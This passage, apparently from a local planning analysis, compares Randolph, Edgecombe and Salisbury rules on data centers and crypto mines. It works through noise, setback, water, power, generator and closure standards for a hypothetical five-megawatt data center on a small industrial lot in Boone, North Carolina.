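| Approval | Conditional zoning for every project | By right for data centers in one industrial district; mines need a rezoning or planned development |
| Noise at the property line | 60 decibels or the earlier background level, whichever is higher | 60 decibels |
| Distance | Study of effects within 1,000 feet of outdoor equipment | 100-foot setback, or 500 feet next to a home |
| Water | Closed-loop or liquid cooling; applicant discloses daily use | Utility confirms it has capacity |
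| Electricity | Grid connection before final approval to occupy | Utility confirms it has capacity |
| Generators | Emergencies, plus testing for up to four hours a month | Fully enclosed |
| Closure | Financial guarantee for removal costs plus 10% | Only by negotiation, in certain cases |

Conditional zoning would be the hardest part of Randolph's package to use in Boone. An owner asks the elected board for a zoning district written for one project, and the board can refuse. Randolph requires this whatever the land's current zoning. Applying that requirement in M-1 would invite a down-zoning claim. Edgecombe's by-right approach fits Boone much better.

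Salisbury, the seat of Rowan County, offers a third model. On June 2 its council adopted a text amendment that limits a data center's size, noise and water consumption. The developer of a planned Flexential data center had asked for the amendment, according to Carolina Public Press' *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (2026). Because the developer asked for them, the limits are evidence of what a working data center can achieve, though residents might reasonably worry that a company would ask for limits it could meet easily. Boone could use them as a starting point for defending somewhat tougher limits in court. It should be more careful about copying the size limit, since an owner might call it a reduction in permitted density.

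### How the rules would work on a small M-1 site

Suppose a developer wants to build a five-megawatt data center in M-1 on a level, square, five-acre lot, about 467 feet on each side. The one-story building has 30,000 square feet of floor space, and its cooling fans are outside. Boone has adopted Edgecombe's by-right approval and setbacks, along with Randolph's rules on studies, cooling and generators.

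A 100-foot setback on every side would leave about 71,000 square feet, enough for the building and its equipment. If a house stood on the adjoining lot, the 500-foot setback would be deeper than the whole site, and nothing could be built there, no matter how quiet it was. Boone would have a stronger case if it replaced the 500-foot rule with a noise limit that protected the house directly.

Edgecombe County's 60-decibel noise limit is probably too high for a quiet valley. County staff measured daytime background levels from the low 50s to the mid-60s around an industrial park, so the limit was close to what people there already heard. Near Murphy, the expected natural level was about 41 decibels. The table assumes the fans are 100 feet from the property line and act as one small source in open air.

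| Distance from the fans | With a 60-decibel limit | With a 50-decibel limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet, at the property line | 60 decibels | 50 decibels |
| 200 feet | 54 decibels | 44 decibels |
| 400 feet | 48 decibels | 38 decibels |
| 800 feet | 42 decibels | 32 decibels |

Under the 60-decibel limit, someone 400 feet away could hear 48 decibels all night, about five times the sound energy of a 41-decibel background. Randolph's version would not help, because it allows 60 decibels or the background level, whichever is higher. The rule would let a developer raise noise further above the background level in a quieter valley.

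Edgecombe's staff originally proposed a nighttime limit of 50 decibels, which the developer in this example could probably meet. If the fans produced 60 decibels at the property line, running them at half speed would cut the noise to about 45 but move only half as much air. Doubling the number of fans would restore the airflow and raise the noise to about 48 decibels. The developer would pay for more fans but use less electricity to run them. Boone could therefore defend 50 decibels at night as a real standard, though planners should first measure background noise in M-1 on several calm winter nights.

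Brian Munley, a physician, warned at Randolph's hearing that sound surveys often leave out low frequencies. The county requires the sound study to analyze separate frequencies, but its noise limit is a single number. Boone could add a separate limit for low-pitched sound. It could also copy Edgecombe's rule that the county chooses an outside firm to check the noise and the applicant pays for the work.

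**The impact study.** A circle with a 1,000-foot radius covers about 72 acres, nearly 2% of Boone. At the town's average density, it would contain about 130 homes, compared with about 33 inside the 500-foot radius in Senate Bill 730. The actual number around an M-1 lot might be much lower. Neighbors and planners would learn from a study what to expect, but in a by-right district the town could not use it to stop a project that met every standard. The study would be most useful if the town also required the developer to show that noise at the nearest home would stay below the limit.

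**Water and power.** A five-megawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would lose about 46,000 gallons of water a day. Randolph's cooling rule might still allow this if the closed loop ended in an evaporative tower. Several residents at the hearing doubted that closed loops are really closed. Boone's rule should specify how the heat leaves the building. The site would also use about 20% of the electricity that New River Light and Power now sells. Edgecombe requires utilities to confirm capacity before a building permit is issued and again in annual reviews. A similar rule in Boone would leave that judgment to New River.

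If the site had three backup generators, testing each for half an hour a month would take an hour and a half, well under Randolph's four-hour cap. The emergency-only rule would also stop the operator from running diesel generators to cut its grid use during New River's monthly peak. The valley would have cleaner air and less noise, but the data center would be less able to help the utility when demand was highest.

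If removing the equipment when a data center closes would cost $1 million, Randolph's rule would require a $1.1 million guarantee, and an engineer would review it every five years. Edgecombe's staff advised that their county could not impose such a guarantee on every by-right project. Boone would need its own legal advice before including one in its rules.

A mine in open-air containers would have much more trouble on the same lot. The residents' readings near Murphy imply about 82 to 87 decibels at 100 feet, which is more than 20 decibels over even Edgecombe's limit. Boone could keep such a mine out with a noise standard that a well-designed building can meet, without risking a separate ban on containers.
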